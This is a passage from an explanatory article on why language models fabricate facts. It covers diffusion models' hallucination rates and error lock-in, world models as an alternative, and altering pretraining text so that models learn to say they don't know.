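|---|---|---|---|---|
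| Wrong answers, as a share of short questions attempted | 85.9% | 95.1% | 89.1% | 92.5% |
| Supported claims in long answers | 40.8% | 27.1% | 37.6% | 34.5% |
| Invented things treated as real | 73.4% | 87.1% | 94.1% | 98.5% |

The diffusion models did worse on every measure in the table. All four are base models, which explains why the rates are so high, and the results are only weak evidence of what a diffusion model could do after good post-training.

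Guo and Tan partly blame these models' inability to change a blank once they have filled it in. An early mistake stays, and the rest of the passage has to fit around it. Sometimes a model fills in a stray number or programming term near the end, and the passage turns into a mathematics problem or a coding tutorial. More rounds of filling in improved Dream's long answers but not LLaDA's. Newer diffusion models can edit words they have already written, but Guo and Tan did not test them.

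Editing should reduce contradictions within an answer. It is less likely to reduce fabrication about arbitrary facts, because a made-up birthday can be consistent with everything around it, and revising the passage gives the model no new information about the date.

### World models

LeCun's preferred alternative is a world model. One network turns an input, such as a video, into an abstract summary, and another predicts the summary of what comes next. The system does not have to predict every pixel or word, so it can ignore details that nobody could predict. In a debate with the physicist Adam Brown, reported by The Decoder, LeCun argued that language models have superhuman knowledge in text form but lack a fundamental understanding of physical reality.

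The best argument for world models is that a system that understood how objects behave could reject physically impossible claims and plan the content of an answer before choosing the words. This might prevent mistakes like advising someone who wants their car washed to walk to the car wash.

It would help much less with names and dates. Birthdays are unpredictable details that an abstract summary can leave out. A world model that had to give one would need to store it or look it up, and abstain if it could do neither. To show that the approach reduces fabrication, its developers would have to connect a world model to a system that answers in text, then compare the combined system with ordinary models on tests such as AA-Omniscience and HalluHard.

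### Teaching uncertainty from the start

Developers could also keep the usual kind of model but change what it learns in pretraining, so that post-training would not have to undo a habit of guessing picked up from enormous amounts of text.

The usual training objective already teaches a model to give every date the same probability when it has no information about a birthday. A new objective would have to teach it what to write in that case.

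Not training a model to predict facts does not by itself stop it from making things up. The fact-store models got no reward for predicting the marked facts, so they learned fewer facts, but they did not learn to abstain. With lookups disabled, they still wrote biographies, and most of the claims were unsupported.

Changing the training text would be more promising. A developer could find facts that appear only once and replace some of them with a statement that the writer doesn't know. The model would then see many examples of writers saying they don't know about obscure subjects, which ordinary web pages rarely contain. This would not contradict the proofs about rare facts, because the model would match the altered text rather than the original.

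This seems feasible, since Feldman and colleagues' annotation programs marked facts in 90 billion tokens of web text. The annotations are not perfect, since only 89% of the 790 checked marked a real fact that the programs had not already marked. To count a fact, the developer would also have to recognise it in different wordings.

The main drawback is that the model would abstain on some facts it could have remembered after seeing them once. It might also learn to abstain whenever a name looks unusual, even if it knows the answer. A fair test would be to pretrain two otherwise identical models, one on the original text and one on the altered text, give both the same post-training with a reward for abstaining, and compare their error rates when they answer the same share of questions.
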